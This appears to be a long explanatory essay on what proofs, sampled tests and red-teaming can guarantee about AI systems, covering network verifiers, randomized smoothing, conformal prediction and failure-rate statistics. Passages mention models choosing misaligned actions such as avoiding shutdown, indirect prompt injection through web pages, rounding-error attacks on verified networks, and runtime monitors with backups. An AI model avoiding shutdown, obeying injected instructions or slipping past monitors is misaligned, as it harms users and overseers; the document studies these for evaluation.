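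The FTC applied these rules to Evolv Technologies in November 2024. Evolv sells scanners that use AI to look for weapons on people entering schools, stadiums and other buildings. The FTC alleged that Evolv deceptively advertised that its scanners would detect all weapons while ignoring harmless personal items. According to the FTC, the scanners missed some weapons in schools and set off alarms for items such as laptops and water bottles. In October 2022 the scanners missed a seven-inch knife, which was then used to stab a student. The FTC said that after school officials changed the sensitivity settings, half of the alarms were false.

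If Evolv claimed that its scanners detect *all* weapons, one missed knife refutes the claim. "Our scanners detect weapons" is a generic and could still be true, just as "birds fly" is true even though penguins don't. But a head teacher choosing a scanner would probably take even the shorter sentence to mean that a large knife will not get through. Detection also depends on the sensitivity setting, which an advertisement could easily leave out. A more sensitive scanner can catch more weapons but also stop more water bottles, so a claim about detection and a claim about false alarms might each be true at some setting, but not both at the same one.

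Evolv agreed to a binding settlement that prohibits it from making unsupported claims about what its scanners can do and let certain schools cancel their contracts. No court decided whether the advertisements were deceptive, so the FTC's account of them remains an allegation.

In October 2026, eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI over its statements about safety. These too are only allegations so far, and they don't establish that any statement was false or that anyone relied on it. Many state consumer-protection laws resemble the federal one, so the courts will probably have to ask what an ordinary reader would have understood by each statement. They may also have to separate claims about how a system behaves from promises about what the company will do. American courts generally don't hold sellers liable for "puffery", meaning praise too vague for a reasonable buyer to rely on. If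 a company calls its product "safe" without saying under what conditions, the vagueness could therefore help its defence, although the experiments on generics suggest that readers may take such a word to promise a great deal.

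## What mathematical proof can guarantee

A reader of an advertisement has to guess how many exceptions it allows. A mathematical proof leaves nothing to guess, because whoever writes one must first define the cases it covers. A verified property of a neural network has the form

N(x) ∈ Y for every x ∈ X,

where N is the network, X is a stated set of inputs and Y is a stated set of acceptable outputs. This is a strict conditional with X as its domain, so a single input in X with an output outside Y refutes it.

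X usually contains far too many inputs to test one by one, so engineers use a verifier, a program that reasons about many inputs at once. Many networks consist largely of ReLUs (rectified linear units), which pass on a positive number unchanged and replace a negative one with zero. Here is a toy network with two of them:

N(x) = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x).

Suppose we want to prove that the output is at most 1 whenever x is between −1 and 1. If x is zero or more, the second ReLU outputs zero and N(x) = x, which is at most 1. If x is negative, the first ReLU outputs zero and N(x) = −x, which is also at most 1. These two cases cover all of the infinitely many inputs in the range.

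A quicker method looks at each ReLU separately. Neither can output more than 1, so the total can't be more than 2. This bound is correct but too weak to prove the property. Exact verifiers work through the cases and always reach an answer if they have enough time. Conservative verifiers use rough bounds, so they are faster but sometimes can't decide. Exact verifiers can be extremely slow because each extra ReLU can double the number of cases. A network with 300 ReLUs has up to 2³⁰⁰ cases, or about 10⁹⁰.

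### Forty-five networks for avoiding collisions

The best-known early success concerns ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Its designers had stored its advice in a table of more than two gigabytes, which was a lot for aircraft hardware, and they explored replacing the table with 45 small neural networks of 300 ReLUs each. Each network takes five inputs: the distance, direction and heading of the other aircraft (the "intruder") and the speeds of both. It then scores five possible pieces of advice, "clear of conflict" and a weak or strong turn to either side, and the system chooses the one with the lowest score. The system selects the network based on the previous advice and how soon the two aircraft will lose their vertical separation.

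Engineers had previously tested the system in 1.5 million simulated encounters, but a network could still give bad advice in situations between the simulated ones. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) presented a verifier that could rule this out. For each property, the verifier searches for an input that would violate it. It builds on the simplex method, a standard way to solve sets of linear inequalities, and temporarily allows a ReLU's input and output to be inconsistent before repairing them. It splits a ReLU into its two cases only after several repairs. Splitting about a tenth of the ReLUs was often enough to settle the rest.

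Katz and colleagues checked ten properties, some on most of the networks and some on just one.

| Situation and required output | Result |
|---|---|
| Intruder distant and much slower: "clear of conflict" scores at most 1,500 | Proved for 41 networks, no answer in time for 4 |
| Same situation: "clear of conflict" never has the worst score | Proved for 1 network, false for 35 |
| Intruder straight ahead and approaching: never "clear of conflict" | Proved for 42 networks |
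| Intruder straight ahead, moving away more slowly: never "clear of conflict" | Proved for 42 networks |
| Large vertical separation: never a strong turn | No answer in time for the 1 network tested |
| Large vertical separation, previous advice "weak left": "clear of conflict" or "weak left" | False for the 1 network tested |
| Four further properties, such as "strong right" for a near intruder approaching from the left | Each proved for the 1 network tested |

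Checking the first property alone took about 110 hours of computing. The counterexample to the "clear of conflict or weak left" property was an input on which the network disagreed with the table it was meant to replace. Simulations had already shown this kind of discrepancy, and the plan was to retrain the network.

The wording in the table is looser than what Katz and colleagues proved. For the approaching intruder, "straight ahead" means within about 3.4 degrees, and the proof applies only when the intruder is 1,500 to 1,800 feet away and both aircraft are flying at more than 950 feet per second. An intruder at 1,400 feet is outside X, so the proof doesn't cover it. The proof also doesn't establish that the pattern is lawlike, and most people's expectation that a network that reacts at 1,500 feet would also react at 1,400 feet depends on that.

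### What the proof leaves out

A proof can't show whether engineers have written down the right property. Katz and colleagues checked the property that "clear of conflict" never gets the worst score when the intruder is far away, and found that it was false for 35 networks. They later learned that this behaviour was acceptable, because the networks are strongly biased towards repeating their previous advice.

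The opposite mistake is more dangerous because no counterexample will reveal it. The property "never clear of conflict when an intruder is approaching head-on" allows any of the four turns, so a network would satisfy it even if it advised a weak left turn when only a strong right turn would avoid the collision.

The proofs also leave out the rest of the aircraft. If a faulty sensor reports 2,000 feet when the intruder is 1,600 feet away, the network receives an input outside X, although the real situation is one the engineers had in mind. The software must also select the right network out of 45, and the aircraft must make the turn in time. Katz and colleagues did not verify that following the advice avoids collisions, which they left to future work. To conclude from their results that "the aircraft will not collide", somebody would have to add a conditional about each of these other parts.

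Even the claim about the network alone may not hold on a real computer, because verifiers usually assume exact arithmetic and computers round. For example, a computer that keeps three significant digits adds 0.4 to 100 and rounds the result to 100, then adds another 0.4 and gets 100 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, then adds 100 and rounds 100.8 to 101. Real computers keep more digits, but running a network can involve millions of operations, and different chips and programs perform them in different orders.

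*Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (Jia and Rinard, 2020) shows that rounding errors can produce a result that a verifier has ruled out. Jia and Rinard used an exact verifier on networks that classify small images. They dimmed an image until the verifier could only just certify that no small change would alter its label. They then used the verifier to find the changed image that came closest to getting a different label, and nudged its pixels at random by less than a millionth until rounding errors changed the label. The verifier had certified that no such image existed. They had to search separately for each way of running the network, because each one rounds differently.

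These images were artificially dimmed, but *Getting a-Round Guarantees* (2022) reports the same kind of failure for unaltered test images. An aircraft is unlikely to come across such an input by chance, because the input has to lie almost exactly on the boundary between two answers, but an attacker who knows the network can search for one. Jia and Rinard recommend verifiers that model rounding exactly or allow for the largest error it could cause, or networks that avoid this type of arithmetic.

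Reluplex also rounds numbers, because exact arithmetic would have been at least ten times slower. Katz and colleagues measured the accumulated error every 5,000 steps and corrected it if it was too large, but they acknowledge that this does not guarantee a correct result. Their results are therefore very strong evidence for the ACAS Xu properties, but not quite a proof.

### Verification in 2025 and 2026

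Verifiers have improved a great deal since Reluplex. Researchers compare them in an annual competition, which eight teams entered in 2025, according to *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* by Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), and eleven entered in 2026. The 2026 winner, α,β-CROWN, combines the two methods used on the toy network. It calculates quick bounds for the whole network and, where those bounds are too loose, splits the problem into cases. It runs on graphics processors and can handle many types of network, including transformers, the type behind most language models.

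However, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) still call neural network verification "an open problem" in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, and the ACAS Xu networks were still among the benchmarks. The organisers also had to deal with rounding. In earlier years they accepted counterexamples that violated a property only approximately, so one tool could prove a property while another "refuted" it, and both could count as correct. Under the 2026 rules, a counterexample must satisfy the stated conditions exactly before it counts against another tool's proof. The organisers check this with one fixed version of the software, and they acknowledge that a different version could give a different verdict on a borderline case.

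Language models are much harder to verify, and researchers generally consider sound verification infeasible because of the models' size, according to *BEAVER* (2025). The paper presents a verifier for a narrower task, calculating upper and lower bounds on the probability that a model's reply to a single prompt will have some property. The verifier explores the tree of possible replies, which branches with every token, and a separate program checks each complete reply.

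Suppose we use this method on one question to the shop's assistant. The replies explored so far have a total probability of 97%, which includes 0.1% for replies that disclose a stranger's order. The unexplored 3% might all be harmless or all be leaks, so the probability of a leak is between 0.1% and 3.1%. Exploring more replies narrows the range, but the upper bound will seldom reach zero.

This guarantee holds without exception, but it is about a rate, so it permits some leaks. It also covers very little, since a customer who rewords the question creates a different prompt that needs a new calculation. The shop can use the method only if it can see the probabilities the model assigns to each token. With a closed model, the developer would have to do the calculation.

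### Certifying a classifier by adding noise

Another way to deal with large networks is to prove something without analysing the network at all. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, start with any image classifier f and build a new one, g. To classify a photo x, g adds random noise to copies of it, has f label each copy and returns the most common label. In symbols, g(x) is the class c with the highest value of

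P(f(x + ε) = c), where ε ~ N(0, σ²I).

Here ε is noise drawn independently for every pixel value from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ.

If somebody alters the photo slightly, the noisy copies of the altered photo will look much like the noisy copies of the original, so the share of votes for each label can't change much. Cohen and colleagues calculated exactly how much. Suppose the winning class has a probability of at least p_A and every other class has a probability of at most p_B. Then g gives the same answer for every image within a distance

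R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

of the original. The function Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. For example, Φ⁻¹(0.99) is about 2.33, because 99% of a normal distribution lies below the point 2.33 standard deviations above its mean.

With noise of σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.99 and p_B = 0.01, the radius is

R = 0.25 × (2.326 + 2.326) ≈ 1.16.

The distance between two images is the square root of the sum of the squared differences between their pixel values, measured on a scale from 0 to 1. A distance of 1 is enough to change one value from black to white, or 100 values by 0.1 each.

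A radius of 1.16 doesn't cover some changes too small to notice. A photo of 224 by 224 pixels with three colour channels has 150,528 values, and brightening each by one step out of 255 moves the photo a distance of √150,528 / 255 ≈ 1.52. The label would probably stay the same, but the proof doesn't guarantee it. The formula can't give a larger radius without more information about f, because for any change larger than R, some classifier with the same probabilities would give a different answer.

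Cohen and colleagues tested the method on 500 photos from ImageNet, which has 1,000 categories. With σ = 0.5, g labelled 57% of the photos correctly. For 37% of the photos, the label was correct and they could certify it out to a distance of 1. These were good results in 2019, when Cohen and colleagues knew of no exact method that worked on networks with more than about 100,000 units.

The certificate itself can be wrong. Nobody can calculate p_A exactly for a large network, so Cohen and colleagues estimated it from 100,000 noisy copies of each photo. They chose a cautious estimate that has at most a 0.1% chance of yielding a false certificate. A company that certified 10,000 photos this way could expect up to ten false certificates, without knowing which. The chance of error comes from the random noise, so the 0.1% limit holds even for unusual photos.

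The certificate also applies only to g. Because g runs f on many copies of each photo, a company might certify g but use f in its product to save money. It would then have no guarantee about the classifier its customers use.

### Conformal prediction

A proof can also be about how often a system is right. Conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and his collaborators developed over decades, makes a system give a set of possible answers instead of one, and guarantees how often the set will contain the right answer.

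Suppose the shop uses a model to sort customers' messages by department. The shop takes 999 old messages whose correct department it knows and scores each one by how badly the model's prediction fits that department. It then finds the 950th lowest score. For each new message, the system lists every department whose score would be no higher than that.

The proof is short. If the new message is just like the old ones, the score of its correct department is equally likely to have any rank among the 1,000. So the score is among the lowest 950 at least 95% of the time, and whenever it is, the list contains the correct department. The guarantee holds even for a bad model, but a bad model's lists are so long that they are of little use.

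The 95% is an average over all messages. Suppose nine tenths of the messages are in English and the lists contain the right department for 99% of them, while for the remaining tenth they do so only 59% of the time. The overall figure is

0.9 × 0.99 + 0.1 × 0.59 = 0.95.

The guarantee holds even though customers who don't write in English get much worse service. A 95% guarantee for every kind of message would be better, but *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) reports a proof that this is impossible for arbitrary continuous data. The shop can still get 95% for each language by repeating the procedure separately for each one, but it has to identify the groups first.

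"Just like the old ones" means that the old and new messages are exchangeable, so any order of them is as probable as any other. This condition fails if the shop introduces family logins and starts to receive questions it has never had before, or if a fraudster writes messages to confuse the model. The mathematics is still correct in these cases, but the 95% no longer follows because the condition is false. A conformal guarantee offers no protection against an opponent, whereas the ACAS Xu proofs cover every input in X, whoever chose it.

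### Guaranteed safe AI and its critics

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), a position paper by David Dalrymple and others, proposes a way to prove claims about how an AI system affects the world. The approach has three components. The world model describes mathematically how the system's surroundings respond to its actions. The safety specification states which outcomes are unacceptable. The verifier supplies a proof that the system meets the specification if the world behaves as the model allows, or else a reliable upper limit on the probability that the system fails to meet it.

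Critics say that nobody can build a good enough world model. Andrew Dickson argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that physics, chemistry and biology have nothing like a complete set of formal rules, and that even with such rules, collecting accurate enough data about the starting conditions would be very hard. In his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds points out that biologists haven't identified about 40% of human RNA, so modelling the effects of a new molecule on the body is far beyond anyone's ability.

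Nora Ammann, a co-author of the position paper, writes in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* that the model must be sound but doesn't have to be exact. A model that puts a temperature somewhere below 50 degrees can be right without giving the actual temperature, and may be enough for a safety proof. Dickson had also written that supporters of the plan expect to prove failure rates of 0%. Martinez Suñe answers that the specification can allow for some probability of harm, as long as that probability is quantified.

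Ammann's reply works well for the shop's assistant. Suppose the world model assumes only that customers may type any text. This assumption is certainly sound and requires no model of customers' psychology, yet it is enough to prove that the restricted database keeps accounts separate, as long as no two customers share a number.

Now suppose the specification is that the assistant must not mislead customers. A model in which customers might believe anything is still sound, but it can't be used to prove that a reply won't mislead them. For that, the engineer needs to know how people interpret what they read. One commenter asked Ammann how anyone could produce a sound model of human psychology. Her reply to the critics works when a system can be safe however people behave, but many of the harms that people worry about from general AI systems depend on how people behave.

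Ammann also proposes monitoring the system in use. If the monitor detects something that the world model doesn't allow, the system switches to a simpler, more trustworthy backup. The verifier may then only need to prove that, for the next two steps, the system will stay in a state from which the backup can recover, which is easier than proving that it will always be safe. Hatfield-Dodds objects that monitoring would be pointless "if you believed that we had a guarantee", and dismisses the plan as vaporware.

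The first objection seems mistaken. The proof applies only if the world stays within the model, and somebody has to check that condition each time, as with Hempel's provisos. A monitor does this continuously, but it can only detect departures in the things it measures, and some harms happen too fast for a backup to prevent. His doubts about feasibility are harder to answer without a working example outside well-understood, closed settings.

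Some supporters would start with the settings that are easiest to formalise. In the comments on Dickson's article *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Steve Omohundro says that engineers don't need to be able to verify every possible program, because they can design new ones to be verifiable. He aims to protect software and hardware against attacks by AI systems, for example by proving that a device cannot leak its cryptographic keys. He expects AI to make such proofs much easier to write.

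Another commenter agrees that programmers could prove a lot about what their own software does, such as that it never runs two motors in opposite directions. It is difficult to prove that the software won't harm anything else. An ordinary-looking series of requests might trigger an unknown bug in a database server somewhere on the internet. To rule this out, the specification would have to describe every such server, including bugs that nobody has found. Making proofs easier to produce would not help, because an AI system can prove such a claim only after somebody has stated it.

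## What sampled tests and adversarial search can show

When nobody can prove a claim about an AI system, evaluators can still test the system. They can run it on a random sample of the situations it will face in use, which gives evidence about how often it fails. They can also search for situations that make it fail, which gives evidence about whether it ever would.

### The rule of three

Suppose the vendor of the shop's assistant draws n conversations at random from the kind the shop receives, runs them and sees no disclosure. If the true disclosure rate is p and the conversations are independent, the chance of this clean result is

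(1 − p)ⁿ.

The higher p is, the less likely a clean result becomes. For a 95% upper bound, the vendor looks for the value of p at which a clean result would have only a 5% chance. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 and taking logarithms gives

n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 3,000 clean conversations, the bound is 3/3,000, or 0.1%.

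The 95% describes the test procedure. If an assistant's true disclosure rate is above 0.1%, a vendor who runs 3,000 conversations will see at least one disclosure more than 95% of the time. The probability that this particular assistant's rate is below 0.1% also depends on how good we had reason to think it was before the test, so it isn't necessarily 95%.

The support assistant discloses data in 1 out of 100,000 conversations. It would pass the test of 3,000 conversations with probability 0.99999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 97%, so a pass hardly distinguishes it from an assistant that never leaks. Even a bound of 0.1% allows up to a thousand leaks in a year of a million conversations.

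| Clean conversations | 95% upper bound on the rate | Chance that the support assistant passes |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 99.7% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 97% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 74% |
| 300,000 | 0.001% | 5% |

A vendor who wants to show that the leak rate is below 1 in 100,000 therefore needs 300,000 conversations without a leak, and an assistant with exactly that rate would almost certainly leak during the test. To pass reliably, an assistant has to leak far less often than the claimed rate, since even one that leaks only once in a million conversations would fail about a quarter of the time.

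The vendor can save a lot of effort by testing merged accounts separately, because only about 3 of 3,000 random conversations concern them. If the vendor instead runs 300 conversations about merged accounts, it has a 95% chance of seeing at least one leak. But it will only do this if it already suspects that merged accounts are a problem.

The rule of three also requires independent tests. If the vendor writes 30 questions and asks each one 100 times, it has run 3,000 conversations but tested only 30 questions. A clean result is good evidence about those 30, but up to about 10% of the questions customers ask could still reliably cause a leak.

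### Failure rates of one in a billion

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, argue that testing can't establish the failure rates that some safety-critical systems need. The best-known requirement was for civil airliners: fewer than 10⁻⁹ catastrophic failures per hour of operation, though officially the figure excluded software faults. Such a strict limit is reasonable because, even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure, and each aircraft has many critical systems.

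Littlewood and Strigini imagine an observer who starts out knowing nothing about a program's failure rate and then watches it run for t₀ hours without failing. They show that the observer should give it a probability of

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

of running for another t hours without failing. If t equals t₀, the probability is one half. After 1,000 clean hours, the program has an even chance of lasting another 1,000, but only about a 0.1% chance of lasting another million. For an even chance of lasting a billion hours, the observer needs to see a billion clean hours first, which is about 114,000 years. Running a thousand copies at once would cut this to 114 years.

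An observer who already has good reasons to trust the program needs less testing, but nearly all of their confidence then has to come from those reasons. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that someone who tests for 1,000 hours and wants to expect a million hours without failure must essentially have expected that before testing.

A developer's track record is one possible reason for trust. If all n of its earlier products met the requirement, and we initially considered every success rate equally likely, the probability that the next one will meet it is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes that is 11/12, leaving a 1 in 12 chance of failure. Even this is optimistic, because it assumes the new product is similar to the old ones. Littlewood and Strigini point out that nobody has a convincing way to measure how similar two programs are.

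Finding and fixing faults can improve reliability more slowly as testing continues. In data from the testing of a command and control system, the total testing time grew almost twelvefold between the 40th failure and the 130th, while the estimated average time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. Faults that cause frequent failures show up early, leaving those that rarely cause failures. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in every 5,000 years of running.

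Any repair may also introduce a new fault, so evidence from before the repair no longer fully counts. This is a particular worry for AI models, because training a model further to fix a leak could change how it answers unrelated questions. The vendor then can't simply add the clean conversations from before the fix to those from after it.

Engineers have long known about these limits but have not always acted on them. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the international standard IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing for systems at its strictest safety level, but also acknowledges that demonstrating extremely high reliability this way is very difficult.

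Some complex software does reach very high reliability. Telephone switches in the United States reportedly kept to a limit of three minutes' downtime a year until a large outage in January 1990. But people could only know this after running many copies for years. One alternative, which Littlewood and Strigini discuss, is to design the surroundings so that the software doesn't need to be that reliable. British nuclear guidelines, for example, did not let anyone assume that safety-critical software would fail less often than once in 10,000 demands. By the rule of three, 30,000 demands without a failure would support that figure, and that much testing is feasible. The shop takes the same approach if it restricts database access to the logged-in customer's number.

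### Forecasting from near misses

An evaluator can run test conversations much faster than an airline can accumulate flying hours. But *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) reports that test sets usually contain hundreds or thousands of queries, while deployed models process billions a day. Its method is meant to close part of this gap by recording more than whether each test passed.

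A model that refuses a dangerous request may still have had a small chance of answering it, because the software picks the words of each reply at random. Jones and colleagues call the probability that a query produces the unwanted behaviour its elicitation probability. A set of 1,000 tests can produce no failures and still include a query that would produce the behaviour one time in 10,000. Their method uses these small probabilities to forecast the highest elicitation probability in a much larger set of queries.

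1. Draw m test queries from the same source as the queries the model will receive in use.
2. Estimate each query's elicitation probability p, either from the probabilities the model assigns to tokens or by running the query many times.
3. Convert each p to a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), which rises as p rises.
4. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line that relates each score to the logarithm of the share of queries scoring at least as high.
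5. Extend the line to a share of 1/n, where n is the number of queries expected in use, and convert the score at that point back to a probability.

Extreme value theory is the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in big samples. It shows that, under fairly general conditions, the top end of a distribution approaches one of three shapes. Jones and colleagues assume the shape is the one called Gumbel, which is why they expect the line in step 4 to be approximately straight.

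This simplified example uses two points instead of ten. Suppose 1 test query in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 10⁻⁶, and 1 in 1,000 has one of at least 10⁻⁴. If the line is straight, each tenfold increase in the number of queries shrinks the size of the exponent by the same factor, which is two thirds here because it falls from 6 to 4. The size of the exponent is then about 2.67 for 10,000 queries, which gives a probability of 0.2%, and about 1.78 for 100,000 queries, which gives 1.7%. A developer that saw no failures in 1,000 tests should therefore expect the worst of 100,000 queries to fail about once in every 60 attempts.

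To check the method, Jones and colleagues had a language model write 100,000 requests for harmful information about each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They made forecasts from samples of 100 to 1,000 requests and compared the forecasts with the results for much larger sets. They also tried a simpler method, which fits a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the top ten. The table converts their average errors from a logarithmic scale into factors.

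| What they forecast | Average error, line through the top ten | Average error, bell curve |
|---|---|---|
| Highest elicitation probability in the larger set | Factor of 50 | Factor of 250 |
| Share of requests above a chosen elicitation probability | Factor of 6 to 7 | Factor of 2,000 to 11,000 |
| Chance of at least one harmful answer, from 1,000 test requests | Factor of 20 | Factor of 300 |

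Although the average error was a factor of 50, 72% of those forecasts were within a factor of ten, so a minority of very bad forecasts must account for much of the average. Of the forecasts that used 900 requests to predict results for 90,000, 86% were within a factor of ten. The forecasts of the highest probability were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the bell curve. This advantage is important because a forecast that is too low gives a developer false confidence.

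These results concern the probability of one exact harmful sentence or keyword, which takes little compute to calculate. In a smaller, more realistic trial, Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote whole answers. The average error for the highest probability fell to a factor of about 1.5, and 75% of the forecasts about whether the worst request would succeed more than half the time were right.

Jones and colleagues also forecast how often a model would choose a misaligned action, such as avoiding being switched off, when its system prompt varied. The questions were multiple choice, so a model's answers may not match what it would do in open-ended work. Forecasts of the highest probability of a misaligned answer were off by 5 percentage points on average. Developers most need a forecast when no test prompt has made the misaligned answer the more likely one. In those cases the average error was 14 points, only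 slightly lower than the 18 points for the simpler bell-curve method.

They made forecasts only for query sets up to a thousand times larger than the test sets. They think the line can be extended further, but checking this would require millions or billions of queries. They also assume that queries in use come from the same distribution as the test queries, which fails if attackers adapt to the model or customers start using it for something new.

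Forecasting is also difficult when risk jumps instead of rising gradually, as it does for the support assistant. An ordinary request might have a 1 in 10³⁰ chance of causing a leak and a request about a merged account a 1 in 100 chance, with nothing in between. A random sample of 1,000 conversations has a 37% chance of containing no merged accounts. If it contains none, the ten highest scores all come from ordinary requests, and the forecast misses the risk from merged accounts. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that a test set may be too small to capture the extreme tail.

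Littlewood and Strigini argued in 1993 that ordinary software fails because of particular, non-obvious combinations of events, whereas a mechanical part may fail because some identifiable stress becomes too great. Two customers sharing a number in a database is an example of such a combination. The results of Jones and colleagues suggest that some harmful answers from language models are more like mechanical failures.

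### When use differs from the tests

If the shop started a discount scheme for couples, conversations about merged accounts could grow from 0.1% of use to 10%. As in the earlier example of distribution shift, the disclosure rate would rise in proportion, here from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1,000. The 3,000 clean conversations from before the scheme were a valid test of the old mix, but most of them were not about merged accounts.

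If the shop has tested each type of conversation separately, it can calculate the new rate in advance. The overall rate is

w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + …,

where w is a type's share of use and r is its failure rate. Running 3,000 conversations about merged accounts would produce about 30 leaks, enough for a fairly precise estimate of r. The shop then only has to predict how many couples will join the scheme. This works as long as the conversations within each type stay much the same.

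A shop that hasn't tested the types separately can still put a limit on the damage if it knows how much the mix has changed. Statisticians measure the change by the total variation distance between the old mix P and the new mix Q:

TV(P, Q) = ½ Σ |P(x) − Q(x)|,

where the sum runs over all types of situation x. For the couples' scheme, it is ½ × (|0.999 − 0.9| + |0.001 − 0.1|) = 0.099. This is the share of conversations that moved from one type to the other. The bound is

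failure rate in use ≤ failure rate in tests + TV(P, Q).

The failure rate can rise by at most the share of conversations that were replaced. It rises by that much if the system fails in every added conversation and never failed in the ones they replaced.

For the shop, the bound is 0.00001 + 0.099, or about 9.9%, which is roughly a hundred times the true new rate of 0.1%. A tighter bound requires knowing something about how the assistant handles each type, because some system could actually reach the worst case. To be sure that a rate of 1 in 100,000 has at most doubled, the shop would need a distance of no more than 1 in 100,000, so the conversations in use would have to match the tests almost perfectly.

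The bound is even less help with a new kind of situation. Suppose family logins come to make up 2% of conversations. The tests included none, so the whole 2% counts towards the distance, and the bound allows for a leak in every one of them. That is 2,000 times the old rate. The rate can't be higher than this, but the shop has learned only that the untested conversations might all go wrong.

It is also unclear what to count as a type. If each exact wording is its own type, almost every conversation in use is new, so the distance is close to 1 and the bound rules nothing out. If "questions about orders" is a single type, the distance may be tiny, but the bound then holds only if people keep asking the same questions about orders in the same proportions, which a fraudster will not do.

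Littlewood and Strigini noted that operating systems were much more reliable at some sites than at others, and that nobody knew how to describe a program's environment well enough to predict its reliability at one site from tests at another. A vendor that sells the same assistant to a florist and a bank has the same problem predicting its reliability for one customer from tests with the other.

Tasks can vary in length as well as subject. OpenAI observes that long-running models have more opportunities to take unwanted actions. If an agent has a 1 in 100,000 chance of doing something harmful at each step, and the steps are independent, the chance of at least one harmful action is about 1 in 10,000 for a task of ten steps and about 1 in 100 for a task of a thousand. A failure rate per task is therefore hard to interpret unless the length of the tasks is also reported.

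### What a counterexample shows

Random sampling will almost never find the crafted request, since no customer has ever sent it. A tester who is trying to mislead the assistant might find it in a day. Developers call this deliberate search red-teaming. A single success refutes a guarantee, but it isn't evidence of how often customers will cause the failure, because the tester chose the request for its effect. Jones and colleagues warn that a search can turn up behaviour too rare ever to occur in practice. If 40 of a tester's 10,000 attempts succeed, the 0.4% success rate describes only that tester's attempts. A more skilled tester might succeed 4% of the time with the same assistant, and customers asking where their parcel is might never cause the failure.

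The Decoder's *Every leading AI agent failed at least one security test* describes a 2025 competition in which nearly 2,000 people launched 1.8 million attacks on AI agents running on 22 models. More than 62,000 attacks succeeded, and every agent failed at least once in every category of attack, which disproves any claim that one of these agents never fails. Determining a failure rate is much harder. Dividing the successes by the attacks gives about 3.4%, but The Decoder also reports an average success rate of 12.7%, so the two figures must weight the attempts differently. Neither figure measures how often ordinary users encounter a violation.

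In the same competition, models tested on a selected set of attacks broke their rules in 20% to 60% of cases after one query and in nearly all cases after ten. We would expect roughly this if the attempts were independent. An attacker with a 20% chance of success per try has an 89% chance of succeeding at least once in ten tries, and one with a 60% chance is almost certain to succeed. The claim that a system "resists 80% of attacks" may therefore be true even if nearly every attacker succeeds within ten tries.

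In late 2026, Gray Swan, which organised the competition, began publishing a comparison of models called the Frontier Hazard Tracker. One of its tests uses 15 indirect prompt injection attacks, which hide instructions in material that the model reads, such as a web page. Google's Gemini 4 Argon and Gemini 4 Carbon had the best results, at 2.3% and 2.5%, and Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL had the worst, at 94.3%.

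News reports describe these percentages in slightly different ways. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* describes them as how often a model was compromised "within 15 attacks", which suggests the chance that at least one of the 15 works. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often* gives the probability of compromise "across 15 different attacks", which could also mean an average for one attack. Assume the attacks are independent. If Argon's 2.3% covers all 15, a single attack works about 1 time in 650. If 2.3% is the average for a single attack, someone who tries all 15 succeeds at least once about 29% of the time.

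Argon did far better than Nemotron on either interpretation, and the comparison is fairer because every model faced the same number of attacks. The result is much weaker evidence of how Argon would perform against a real attacker, who can stop after one attempt or make thousands, and can invent attacks that aren't among the 15. According to iAfrica, the tracker also found that safeguards against chemical and biological misuse weaken under sustained pressure.

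### When a search finds nothing

An empty search is only good evidence if the search would probably have found a failure had there been one. Let q be the probability, before the search, that some request would get the assistant to disclose data, and let s be the probability that the testers would find such a request if it exists. If they find nothing, the probability that one exists falls to

q(1 − s) / (1 − qs).

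Say we start out 90% confident that some request would make the assistant disclose data. If the search had a 50% chance of finding such a request when one exists, an empty result only reduces our confidence to 82%. If the search had a 95% chance, our confidence falls to 31%. Two reports could therefore both state "our testers found no way to make the assistant disclose data" and deserve very different amounts of trust.

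Nobody knows s for a real search. The vendor could estimate it by secretly planting ten flaws in a copy of the assistant and counting how many the testers find. Finding nine would be encouraging, but somebody had to think of the planted flaws, so they may be easier to find than flaws nobody has thought of.

A search can also fail for reasons that more of the same effort won't fix. Jones and colleagues point out that automated searches miss behaviours when they try the wrong kind of input, or when they settle on an attack that works better than similar ones but not as well as some very different ones. A team that tests only typed messages could search for a year without finding that the assistant obeys instructions in a photo of a receipt.

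The formula for clean running time also applies here, with the same limitation. If we knew nothing beforehand and testers have searched for 200 hours without success, there is an even chance that they will also find nothing in the next 200. This assumes that they keep working in the same way. Once somebody has a new idea, or a stronger AI model takes over the search, the first 200 hours are a poor guide to the next ones.

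When a search finds no failures, a buyer should ask who carried it out, for how long, by what methods and with how much access to the system. A buyer can weigh a claim such as "Two engineers who knew the assistant's system prompt tried for two weeks to make it disclose data and failed", but that result doesn't support the much broader claim that the assistant can't be tricked.

Forecasts can help a little in deciding how to spend a limited search budget. Jones and colleagues compared an expensive model that wrote better attacks with a cheap one that could write many more for the same money. Choosing by forecast was right in 63% of 223 settings, compared with 54% for always choosing the option that was better more often. When the two options differed by more than a factor of a hundred, choosing by forecast was right 79% of the time.

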